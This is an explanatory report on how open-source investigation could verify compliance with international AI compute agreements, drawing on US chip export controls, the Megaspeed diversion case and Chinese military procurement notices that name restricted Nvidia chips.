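# Open-source investigation methods for verifying compliance with international AI agreements

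## The agreements, the declarations and the sources an outsider can use

Open-source investigation uses information that anyone may lawfully obtain, free or for a fee. The term is unrelated to open-source software. Journalists use this method to trace sanctioned ships, and private researchers use it to monitor nuclear sites. They draw on trade records, company registers, court files, satellite images and other material that governments, courts and firms release for their own purposes. A newer question is whether the same material could show that a state is complying with an international agreement on AI.

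Such an agreement would probably limit compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips. Chips are costly physical objects that few companies can make, so they are easier to count than code or ideas. As of December 2026, no binding international limit on compute or training exists, so there is no record of how well outsiders can police one. The evidence has to come from related problems, mostly the smuggling of export-controlled chips, with sanctions and nuclear arms control as older comparisons.

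### Where the talks stand

The United States and China have so far agreed to little more than talks on AI. An account from Fudan University traces the dialogue to a meeting of the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round of talks in Geneva in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a new intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Washington that September, they added a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

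ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the September deal. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind, and the Chinese side called them the AI Dialogue. Otherwise the two passages nearly match. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither contains a limit, a duty to report chips or a right to inspect. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

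The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An outsider would have almost no way to check that promise, because a command procedure doesn't involve shipments or buildings that can be observed, as an agreement on chips would. An agreement on chips does not look close, though. Euronews' headline that day was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two men expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

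### American chip controls since 2022

The rules that do exist are national laws. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, restricted exports of advanced computing chips and chip-making items. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that updated the controls a year later, describes these restrictions. From November 2023, the licence requirement also covered companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau, including their subsidiaries anywhere in the world. The bureau confirmed this reading in May 2026, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). Whether a sale in Singapore is legal can therefore depend on who owns the buyer.

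In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration later declined to enforce. In January 2026 the US government loosened the rules for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, by reviewing licence applications for China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions (Federal Register, 2026) cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers, and require the recipient to screen out unauthorised remote users. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips had still not shipped by mid-September.

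The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, then tightened controls by requiring licences for chips bound for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. It also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means redirecting goods from the buyer or use stated on paper to a forbidden one. The rule also formally scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule.

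The United States imposed the controls on its own authority, not by treaty, so a Chinese buyer who evades them breaks American law but no international limit on compute. Still, the controls have given some people strong reasons to hide chips and others strong reasons to look for them, which makes them the closest thing there is to a field trial of open-source verification.

### Four claims a party might have to make

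Under an agreement, each party would make statements, called declarations, about its chips, sites or training runs, and others would then check them. For most conceivable limits on compute, the four claims to check are how many chips a party holds, where they are, what its factories are making, and what training runs it has carried out.

Chips, chip factories and training runs leave very different traces. Chips are bought and shipped across borders, so an outsider can compare a declared total with known deliveries. The difference between the chips known to have arrived and those actually found is the accounting gap. To locate chips, an outsider can look for buildings with large power supplies. Advanced chip factories are few, and Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could estimate the maximum output of a factory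 from its floor area or its number of lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon. A training run is harder to detect because it takes place inside a building that its owner may well have declared, and from outside it looks the same as running a chatbot.

Checking a declaration is also a different task from finding something undeclared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on this distinction. The verifier confirms that declared uses of compute were what the party said they were, and separately confirms that known data centres have no unexplained spare capacity and that no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips exist. Checking a declaration is much easier for an outsider, because the declaration gives an address and a number that a single solid fact can contradict. A search for undeclared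 sites has to cover a whole country, and finding nothing proves little.

Baker and colleagues propose six main layers of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between chips, power meters and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They include satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements. That ranking seems right if the test is, as it is for them, whether a method works against a state determined to cheat. But much of the hardware on their list does not exist yet, while outsiders can already buy shipment records and satellite images.

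### Counting compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"), and the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 of them a second in a number format common in training. Real runs waste some of that. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 a second, from each of 3,000 chips for 100 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so

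3,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

Wasil and colleagues give about that figure for the most powerful systems of 2024. Running 1,500 chips for 200 days would give the same total. So a cap on chips does not by itself cap the size of a run, and an investigator who has counted the chips still needs to know how long they ran and what they were used for.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Nvidia's H20, a slower model made for the Chinese market, has roughly 15 per cent of the H100's peak speed, so 20,000 H20s count as about 3,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion is crude because it ignores memory and networking, which can be quite good even on a chip with a low peak speed.

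A threshold is the quantity of chips or FLOP above which an agreement's duties or bans apply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the November 2026 American rule as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", counted across a single data centre or several linked ones. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips would need a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

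### What the public sources record

Customs data is the usual starting point for tracking chip shipments. A shipment-level record typically has a date, a sender, a recipient, a product code, a weight and a declared value. Some governments release these records and commercial vendors resell them, but many other governments publish only monthly totals by product and partner country. The United States makes cargo manifests public for ships but not for aircraft, and expensive servers often travel by air. Product codes are also broad. Heading 8471 in the international system covers computers of nearly every kind, from laptops to AI servers.

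An investigator who finds a company's name on a shipment can look it up in a company register, which gives its founding date, address, directors and sometimes its shareholders and accounts. Investigators use these details to spot shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and hide who is buying, selling or paying. The main goal is to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the register lists other names. Many registers leave that person out, and in 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down the rule that had opened beneficial-ownership registers to the general public.

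Universities, military units and other public bodies, unlike private companies, also publish notices of what they want to buy and who won the contract. These notices can include a chip's model name, quantity and price, details that customs records seldom contain. They are evidence of demand, but a contract award doesn't prove that the chips were delivered.

A data centre's building permit, or the environmental permit for its backup generators, may show floor plans, cooling equipment and electrical capacity before construction starts, often under the name of an obscure project company. Commercial satellite images then show whether the data centre was built, but not which chips are inside. Wasil and colleagues note that the sharpest commercial satellites resolve details of less than a metre, enough to identify specialised cooling units, and that infrared images can reveal waste heat.

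Teardowns provide evidence about manufacturing claims. A laboratory buys a device, opens it and examines the chips under a microscope to work out who made them and by what process. This is strong physical evidence about that device but very weak evidence of how many others exist. For training runs, the main public source is the developer's technical paper, which may state the chip type, the hours of use and the quantity of data. Outsiders can redo the arithmetic, but the developer chose which figures to include.

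Court files are relevant to all four claims. Indictments and lawsuits can contain invoices, messages and bank transfers that investigators obtained by legal compulsion and that a member of the public could not have obtained alone. These files tend to become available late, and an indictment is an accusation until a court rules on it.

### From a shipment to a building: an invented example

Suppose a purchased customs record shows 320 units under heading 8471 arriving at a Southeast Asian airport for a company called Larkmoor Digital. The declared value is $96 million and the weight is 42 tonnes. Each unit is therefore worth $300,000 and weighs about 130 kilograms, which is far too much for an office machine but about right for an AI server with eight chips. The investigator's working guess is that the shipment contains 2,560 chips.

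The local register shows that Larkmoor is eleven months old, has $10,000 in capital and shares its address with an accountancy firm. Larkmoor's only shareholder is a holding company in a second country. The annual report of a listed Chinese technology group names that holding company as a wholly owned subsidiary. If the guess about the chips is correct, the American licence rule applies, because the ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

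Larkmoor's director also runs a property company that holds a permit for a data centre with a 30-megawatt power supply. Satellite images show a bare roof in March and rows of cooling units in July. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the shipment would use about 4 megawatts. The site could therefore power the shipment, but most of the supply would remain unexplained.

Each step has a possible innocent explanation. The director may be a hired nominee who sits on two hundred boards. The servers may have left again the next week, in which case the country was only a stop on the way to their real destination. The chain depends on four inferences: these are AI servers, this is the owner, this is the site, and the servers are in it. If each is 90 per cent likely and independent of the others, the whole chain is about 66 per cent likely. That is enough to justify questioning the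 company, but it is weak evidence to present to another government.

### Where these sources fit among verification methods

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods into three groups by how much cooperation each requires. National technical means, which in arms control are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, need no cooperation from the suspected state. Wasil and colleagues extend the term to whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Access-dependent methods need permission to enter, and hardware-dependent methods need agreed rules on how chips are made. The table lists each method with the nearest public source and the evasion that Wasil and colleagues describe.

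| Group | Method | Nearest public source | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Commercial satellite images | Underground sites, concealed cooling |
| National technical means | Whistleblowers | Court files, once an insider has talked | Secrecy, small organisations |
| National technical means | Energy monitoring | Permits showing electrical capacity | Masked power use, siting inside a power plant |
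| National technical means | Customs data analysis | Purchased shipment records | Local chip manufacture, older chips |
| National technical means | Financial intelligence | Company registers, purchasing notices | Shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Data-centre inspections | None | Hidden hardware, doctored logs |
| Access-dependent | Chip-factory inspections | Teardowns | Concealed production capacity |
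| Access-dependent | Developer inspections | Technical papers | Concealed code, work at an unregistered organisation |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | None | Altered chips, false locations |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip-based reporting | None | Altered firmware, distributed training |

Most of the public sources belong with national technical means, but they are weaker than what a government has because an outsider sees only what someone chose to publish. A government has its own complete customs files, can order banks to report suspicious payments, and can arrange end-use checks, in which officials or the seller visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be.

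Wasil and colleagues hope that methods with different weaknesses will compensate for one another. That works when the weaknesses are different. But one well-made shell company can make the customs record, the register entry and the building permit all misleading, so that the three sources together provide little more evidence than one.

### Judging an investigation

The detection rate is the share of real violations that a method finds. A false alarm is a lawful site, shipment or purchase that the method wrongly flags as a violation. If a country has 1,000 data centres and ten of them breach an agreement, a method with an 80 per cent detection rate catches eight. If it also flags 5 per cent of the 990 lawful ones, that adds about 50 false alarms, and only about one flag in seven is real. When violations are rare, most flags can be false even if the method flags only a small share of lawful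 sites.

These rates are hard to obtain for real cases. Calculating the detection rate requires the total number of violations, including those nobody found, and published cases are selected for success. A later trial or inspection sometimes reveals part of what investigators missed.

Delay matters as much, because Wasil and colleagues want warning before a state gains any meaningful advantage from cheating. If Larkmoor's 2,560 chips are H100s running at 40 per cent of peak, they would complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about 113 days. An investigator who waits two months for the customs record and spends two more checking registers and permits would find the site only after the model was finished.

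Open sources have an advantage over secret ones in convincing third parties, because anyone can buy the same satellite image and check it. Baker and colleagues list the difficulty of third-party verification among the drawbacks of national intelligence. The accused state can still offer an innocent explanation for each link in the evidence, or refuse to discuss the matter. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could make such a refusal a violation in itself, and that nuclear non-proliferation practice already treats it as a sign of guilt. Under such a rule, the 66 per cent case against Larkmoor might be enough, since it would only have to justify an official demand for an answer.

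## Megaspeed: comparing trade records with chips found on site

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is a real case similar to Larkmoor but far larger. Customs records show that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. US officials suspect that some of the rest went to China. The US government has opened a criminal investigation but had announced no charges against Megaspeed by mid-November 2026. The company denies wrongdoing.

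### From a games company to Nvidia's biggest buyer in the region

Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reports that 7Road split it off in 2023. That November, a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, bought Megaspeed, and four days later Nvidia made Megaspeed an official Cloud Partner. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed* (2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. Over the next two years, it became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its imports came to at least $4.6 billion, about 800 times that cash balance, and it has not explained where the money came from.

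Many of Megaspeed's customers are Chinese, including the technology group Alibaba. American rules then allowed companies to rent chips outside China to Chinese users, so serving these customers was not in itself an offence. Megaspeed would have broken the rules if it had sent restricted chips into China without a licence, or if it was really a Chinese company when it bought them. Customs records and site visits can help show whether the chips went to China, and company registers can help show whether Megaspeed was Chinese.

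### Reading a Malaysian import record

In early 2024 Megaspeed set up a Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Between June 2024 and June 2025 Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion. The Times found the shipments in customs data sold by the firm ImportGenius and printed one record field by field.

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
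|---|---|---|
| Date | June 27, 2024 | Places the shipment in a buying pattern |
| Importer | Speedmatrix, Klang, Malaysia | An address to visit: reporters found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign |
| Exporter | Aivres Systems, San Jose, California | A parent to look up: Inspur, a Chinese firm on a US trade blacklist since 2023 |
| Product code | 8471809000 | Very little, since heading 8471 covers most computers |
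| Description | Servers containing Nvidia H800 chips | A model name to compare with the American controls |
| Declared value | $25,416,423 | A rough guide to quantity |
| Route | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, by air | No public American manifest to compare it with |

The printed fields do not include the number of chips. The Larkmoor example uses a price of $300,000 for a server with eight chips. At that price, $25.4 million would buy about 85 servers, or 680 chips. If the true price were a fifth higher, the count would drop to around 565.

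Because Aivres is based in California, it could buy Nvidia chips freely even though its parent could not. Its name as the exporter was therefore a reason to investigate further, but it did not prove an offence. The description of the goods was more useful. Bringing these servers into Malaysia was legal, and Speedmatrix had no obvious reason to disguise them. Anyone sending the same servers on to China would have had a strong reason to describe them more vaguely on the form.

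### Official inspections, 2024 and 2025

The US government began investigating Megaspeed before the press did. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) dates the start of the inquiry to 2024 and attributes it to the Commerce Department's own monitoring of possible chip diversion. In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, according to people who spoke to the Times. The official worried that some companies show their chips to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere, which is easier if the hardware has not been installed, though a new data centre may well have boxed hardware while it waits for power. US officials suspected that some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

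The Times published its investigation more than a year after that visit. Its reporters worked in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people, including current and former officials who knew about the inquiry. So the case is a poor test of whether an outsider would have picked Megaspeed out of the customs data unprompted.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service opened their own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases. In May, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. On June 24, American agents carried out an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang (Huang Le), then its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month.

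In a statement on the police investigation of Huang and Megaspeed, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (2026) describes the June check as voluntary and as the first the Singapore government had heard of American interest in the company. The Times' sources had said that US officials raised their concerns with Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia after the September 2024 visit. These accounts seem incompatible, even though the US and Singapore governments are on good terms.

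The ministry also explained why its police had made slow progress. The companies under investigation had bought the servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone somewhere else. The police could question the chief executive and hold her passport, but they could not trace the servers by themselves. They could not rely on the companies' declarations in Singapore, so they needed records from the country where the servers started and the countries where they ended up. Singapore asked the United States in July 2025, and several times from September, for help in getting information from Supermicro, an American server supplier, but had received little by November 2026. In February 2026 the police decided they had too little evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, though they gave her a stern warning for knowingly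 supplying inaccurate information.

### The accounting gap

Bloomberg published its count in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the two figures that matter. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed had imported hardware containing at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Across Megaspeed's sites, Nvidia had catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. The accounting gap is therefore

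136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors,

or 37 per cent of everything imported. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts the missing processors to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent of peak speed, and if someone could connect them all in one cluster, they would complete a 10^25 FLOP run in under three days.

The number of chips imported and the number found on site are both less certain than they look. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which summarises Bloomberg's work, explains that the import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by a vendor called Big Trade Data. In dollars, that figure is more than double what the Times had found for Speedmatrix. Bloomberg's figure adds Indonesia and runs several months later, but nobody has published a reconciliation of the two totals. The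 site figure comes from converting counts of servers and racks into numbers of processors.

Timing could account for part of the gap. The November 2025 imports included 17,544 GB300 processors, a new model. If Nvidia made its catalogue before these arrived, the comparable import figure is about 118,500 and the gap shrinks to about 32,500, which is still large.

The mix of models is harder to explain. More than half of the imports, at least 68,000 chips, were Blackwells, the newest generation, so at most 68,000 were older chips. But Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand Blackwells on their data-centre visits. If the 86,000 chips catalogued included so few Blackwells, they would include more older chips than had been imported. Perhaps the two inspection figures come from different sets of visits, or some hardware reached Megaspeed by a route that the customs data missed. The figure of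 50,000 is best treated as a rough estimate of how many chips are unaccounted for.

### What Nvidia said about the missing chips

Nvidia has consistently said that it found no diversion. In October 2025 it told the Times that its staff had visited that week and seen "a small commercial cloud", a description that is hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's imports of more than 100,000 processors. In mid-November it told Bloomberg that the processors its partners had shipped were "where they are supposed to be". In December it added that it had checked separate warehouses, that the hardware there had not gone to China, and that it had identified "substantially" all of the products sent. It would not say how many chips were in the warehouses, or whether they accounted for the difference.

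An undercount that Bloomberg reported a year later may explain some of this. Nvidia had told US officials how many chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, but the figure was 50,000 too low, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which then sell to the final customer, so its own list of who owns the chips can be incomplete. If the inspectors worked from such a list, they could have found every chip on it and honestly reported no problems while missing the other 50,000.

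At least four innocent causes would produce a gap like this one. The table lists them alongside diversion, with the evidence that would tell them apart.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who has that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are in storage, waiting for a building or for power | A warehouse count by serial number | Megaspeed, Nvidia |
| The chips arrived after the inspectors had left | Dates of each visit and each delivery | Nvidia, customs vendors |
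| The count is wrong, for instance because servers that moved from Malaysia to Indonesia appear twice | Serial numbers on both import records | Customs services, Megaspeed |
| Megaspeed lawfully sold the chips or placed them with another operator | Contracts, payments, export permits | Megaspeed, banks, Malaysia |
| Somebody sent the chips to China | Matching serial numbers in China, freight records, payments from Chinese buyers | Chinese buyers, freight firms, banks |

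Outsiders can obtain almost nothing in the right-hand column except the delivery dates. Nvidia has relied on storage to explain the gap, and a count of the chips in the warehouses would do much to confirm it. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, which makes the catalogue of 86,000 seem less reliable too.

Other evidence suggests a link to China but doesn't show that any chip went there. A 2024 presentation for Megaspeed's investors promoted a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". Investigators then found a Chinese company with the same branding that had advertised for people to work on restricted Nvidia processors near a Shanghai site. But Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers, and Malaysia's trade ministry said it had seen no clear evidence of violations.

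Even a complete count can go out of date. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays an allegation that smugglers installed other chips, not Megaspeed's, in data centres outside China, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Megaspeed may have had a legitimate reason to move its own hardware. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres, a large Asian operator, told its lenders in February 2026 that another tenant had taken over all 68.4 megawatts set aside for Megaspeed. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 45,000 chips. Any Megaspeed chips that were there had to go somewhere else, and Nvidia declined to say whether it had visited Megaspeed's operations there in recent months.

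### Tracing the owners

Finding the chips would not show whether Megaspeed was allowed to buy them. Tan's company bought Megaspeed in November 2023, the month the American licence rule for subsidiaries of Chinese companies took effect. Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed belonged to a company based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Reporters traced the company's ownership back in five steps.

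1. They looked up Megaspeed's current shareholder and found a shell company that Tan Yong Pong, also known as James Tan, owned. He is Singaporean but lives in Shanghai.
2. They went to the shell company's registered address. It was an accounting firm, where employees did not know how to reach him.
3. They looked for the previous shareholder. Until November 2023 it had been Huang Le Ltd, a company in the British Virgin Islands that Alice Huang controlled.
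4. They looked for the shareholder before that, which was 7Road. Its own owners include the Chinese central government and several local governments.
5. They compared the people involved. Before joining Megaspeed, Huang had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road.

The first two steps are consistent with what Nvidia said, since the owner on paper is a Singaporean. The other three show where the company came from and whom its founder knew. None of the five shows whether Tan holds the shares for himself or as a nominee for somebody else, so they do not establish who really owns the company. An agreement between a nominee and the real owner would be private. The loans that paid for the chips might reveal who was taking the risk, but banks do not publish them either.

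Offshore registers make the work harder, and the British Virgin Islands, for example, has no fully public register of beneficial owners. According to Voidly, a site that compiles accountability data, applicants with a "legitimate interest", such as investigating money laundering, have been able to request an entry for $75 since April 2026, but the company has five business days to object. A journalist's request may therefore alert the company under investigation.

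The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington nonprofit, had analysed company and trade records for the Times. In September 2026 it published its own map of Megaspeed's ownership, alongside a study of Chinese university purchases. C4ADS (2026) described a web of ultimate beneficial owners who "may have ties" to China. That wording is cautious, even after nearly a year of public scrutiny, and falls well short of a finding that Megaspeed was a Chinese company in disguise.

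C4ADS also searched trade data for restricted Nvidia chips leaving Vietnam, India and Malaysia for Hong Kong and China. It found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. Epoch AI values the processors missing from Megaspeed's sites at about $1.7 billion, more than a hundred times as much. If those processors did go to China, almost all of them must have been mislabelled or taken routes that C4ADS could not see. Trade records of this sort were used to count the chips entering Malaysia, but they were of little use for finding chips that left.

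### Imports after the sales ban

In November 2026 Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025 and that the ban was still in force. Bloomberg had Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 processors worth about $787 million in November 2025, five months into the ban.

Nvidia's spokesman said that the Commerce Department had since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. That permission probably does not explain this delivery, because 17,544 processors is far more than most companies would need as spares, and the declared value of about $45,000 each looks like the price of new equipment. A server maker might have bought the chips before June and delivered them in November, so Megaspeed could have received them without Nvidia breaking its own ban. The customs form could also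 name the wrong importer. The purchase contract and serial numbers would show which of these happened, but they are not public.

Bloomberg's December 2025 report had already mentioned a batch of Blackwells arriving in November, so the trade data was available within weeks. The contradiction took another eleven months to emerge because Nvidia's public statements in 2025 had given little hint of a ban. In October, Nvidia said only that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months. In mid-November, it said it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and been told no. A customs record can contradict a company's account only after the company has given one, which is a good argument for making declarations public, or at least giving them to the other parties on a fixed date.

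### The criminal investigation

Press reporting put pressure on officials. Four days after the Times published its investigation, US Senator Cotton (2025) asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership, which the department was already doing. Official confirmation came only in November 2026, after a personal scandal at Nvidia had drawn attention to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in their joint statement that Justice had taken the lead in the criminal case after the June 2025 check.

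Reports differ on how Commerce came to halt its Megaspeed inquiry. According to 黃's *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (2026), the Times reported that Commerce had stopped the inquiry and passed the case to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) attributes the pause to a request from Justice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce of ignoring reports about the company, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). If departments of one government disagree this openly about a case, another government could easily find reasons to reject it.

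The joint statement announced no charges and gave no number of missing chips. As of November 17, Megaspeed was not on the Commerce Department's Entity List, the trade blacklist that includes Inspur. The company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. Singapore has brought charges in a wider case about server purchases, most recently announced in the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). That case should not be read as one against Megaspeed. On November 12, the Ministry of Home Affairs described its investigation of the company and six individuals as still open.

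### Checking a declared inventory

Purchased trade records can catch a party that declares too few chips, but they are nearly useless for detecting whether declared chips have been moved. Suppose an agreement had required Singapore to declare Megaspeed's processors, and it had declared 86,000. Any other party could have bought the customs data, pointed to the missing 50,000 and demanded an explanation, without needing spies or inspectors. But if Singapore had declared all 136,000, the customs data would have matched the declaration even if 50,000 of the chips had left for China the week before.

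To catch that, inspectors need to see the chips, but not many of them. Suppose the declaration listed serial numbers and sites, and inspectors could choose which chips to check. With 50,000 of 136,000 missing, a chip chosen at random has a 63 per cent chance of being where it should be. The chance that ten such chips are all present is 0.63^10, or about 1 per cent. If only 1 per cent of the chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 300 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a missing one. They would also have to visit every site at nearly the same time, since an owner with a few days' warning could move the same servers between sites.

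## Chinese purchasing notices that name restricted chips

The customs records of Megaspeed's imports end in Malaysia and Indonesia. To find out whether restricted chips reach China, an investigator can also start with the Chinese buyer. Some purchasing notices from Chinese universities, military units and local governments specify American AI chips by model name.

Chinese universities name restricted chips openly partly because requesting them breaks US rules, not Chinese law, so they have had little reason to disguise the requests. Under a treaty that bound China, the same notice would be evidence against the buyer's own government, and fewer buyers would write one. Searching these notices has therefore probably worked better for checking export controls than it would for checking a treaty.

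### From a tender to an award

China's Government Procurement Law, in force since 2003, requires public bodies to publish most of their tenders. The armed forces have their own procurement channels. A purchase usually produces a tender notice, which lists the buyer, the goods, their specifications, the budget and the bid deadline, and later an award notice, which gives the winner and the price.

For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They recorded the contract value, the bids, the winner and the other bidders when the notice included them. The 2,090 notices with a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Tenders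 contain more technical detail than awards, so an analyst normally needs the tender to find the chip and the award to find the seller.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China’s military and suggest that it wants bids from commercial firms outside the traditional defence industry. Those firms need to see the requests in order to bid, which may explain why the military advertises them.

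### Matching the chip, the buyer and the seller

C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* describes an award in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology bought four Nvidia A100s, a data-centre chip older than the H100, for a "refined communications management platform". The United States had restricted the A100 since October 2022, so the date and model name together make the purchase suspect. The buyer is a state institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Corporate records identify the seller, Unigroup Guoxin, as a subsidiary of the state-linked Tsinghua Unigroup, and C4ADS found that it was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

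A military tie is easiest to establish when the buyer is on the US Entity List, because the analyst only has to match names. Other ties take more judgement. C4ADS flags Shanghai Maritime University, for example, on the thin basis that it has supplied a design institute belonging to the state shipbuilder, which also makes warships. A graduate of Beihang University, which is on the Entity List, told The Wire China, a news magazine, that American universities also take defence money and train engineers for arms makers.

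The Wire China started with the sellers instead, comparing the more than 120 Chinese firms in Nvidia's partner directory with a procurement database from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply universities, companies or laboratories on the Entity List, though the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products. One partner, Xiamen Yuanchou, had given registration officials phone numbers that subsidiaries of the blacklisted server maker Inspur also use. At least 22 inventors on its patent applications shared names with inventors at an Inspur subsidiary, which is too many to explain easily as coincidence.

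### What the searches found

In 2024, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the buyers were on the Entity List. These counts can't be used to calculate a violation rate, because nobody knows how many of the documents covered purchases that could have involved such chips.

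WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reviews a smaller and more relevant set of more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name an AI chip by model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These figures count records, not chips, and they include purchases from before the bans. The A800, which Nvidia made for China, was legal to sell there for about a year. Only records of purchases made after a chip was banned are evidence of evasion.

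The same records are much better evidence of supply routes. WireScreen mapped 374 companies around the purchases, from large listed firms to shell companies with one employee, and found some that had switched from food trading to chip distribution in a day. Military buyers often asked for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a signals intelligence unit in Nanjing that included four Nvidia workstations in a $354,000 construction contract. The army's logistics force awarded a contract worth 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for time on a commercial provider's chips. Renting leaves customs officers nothing to intercept, because the military sends its work to the data centre as data.

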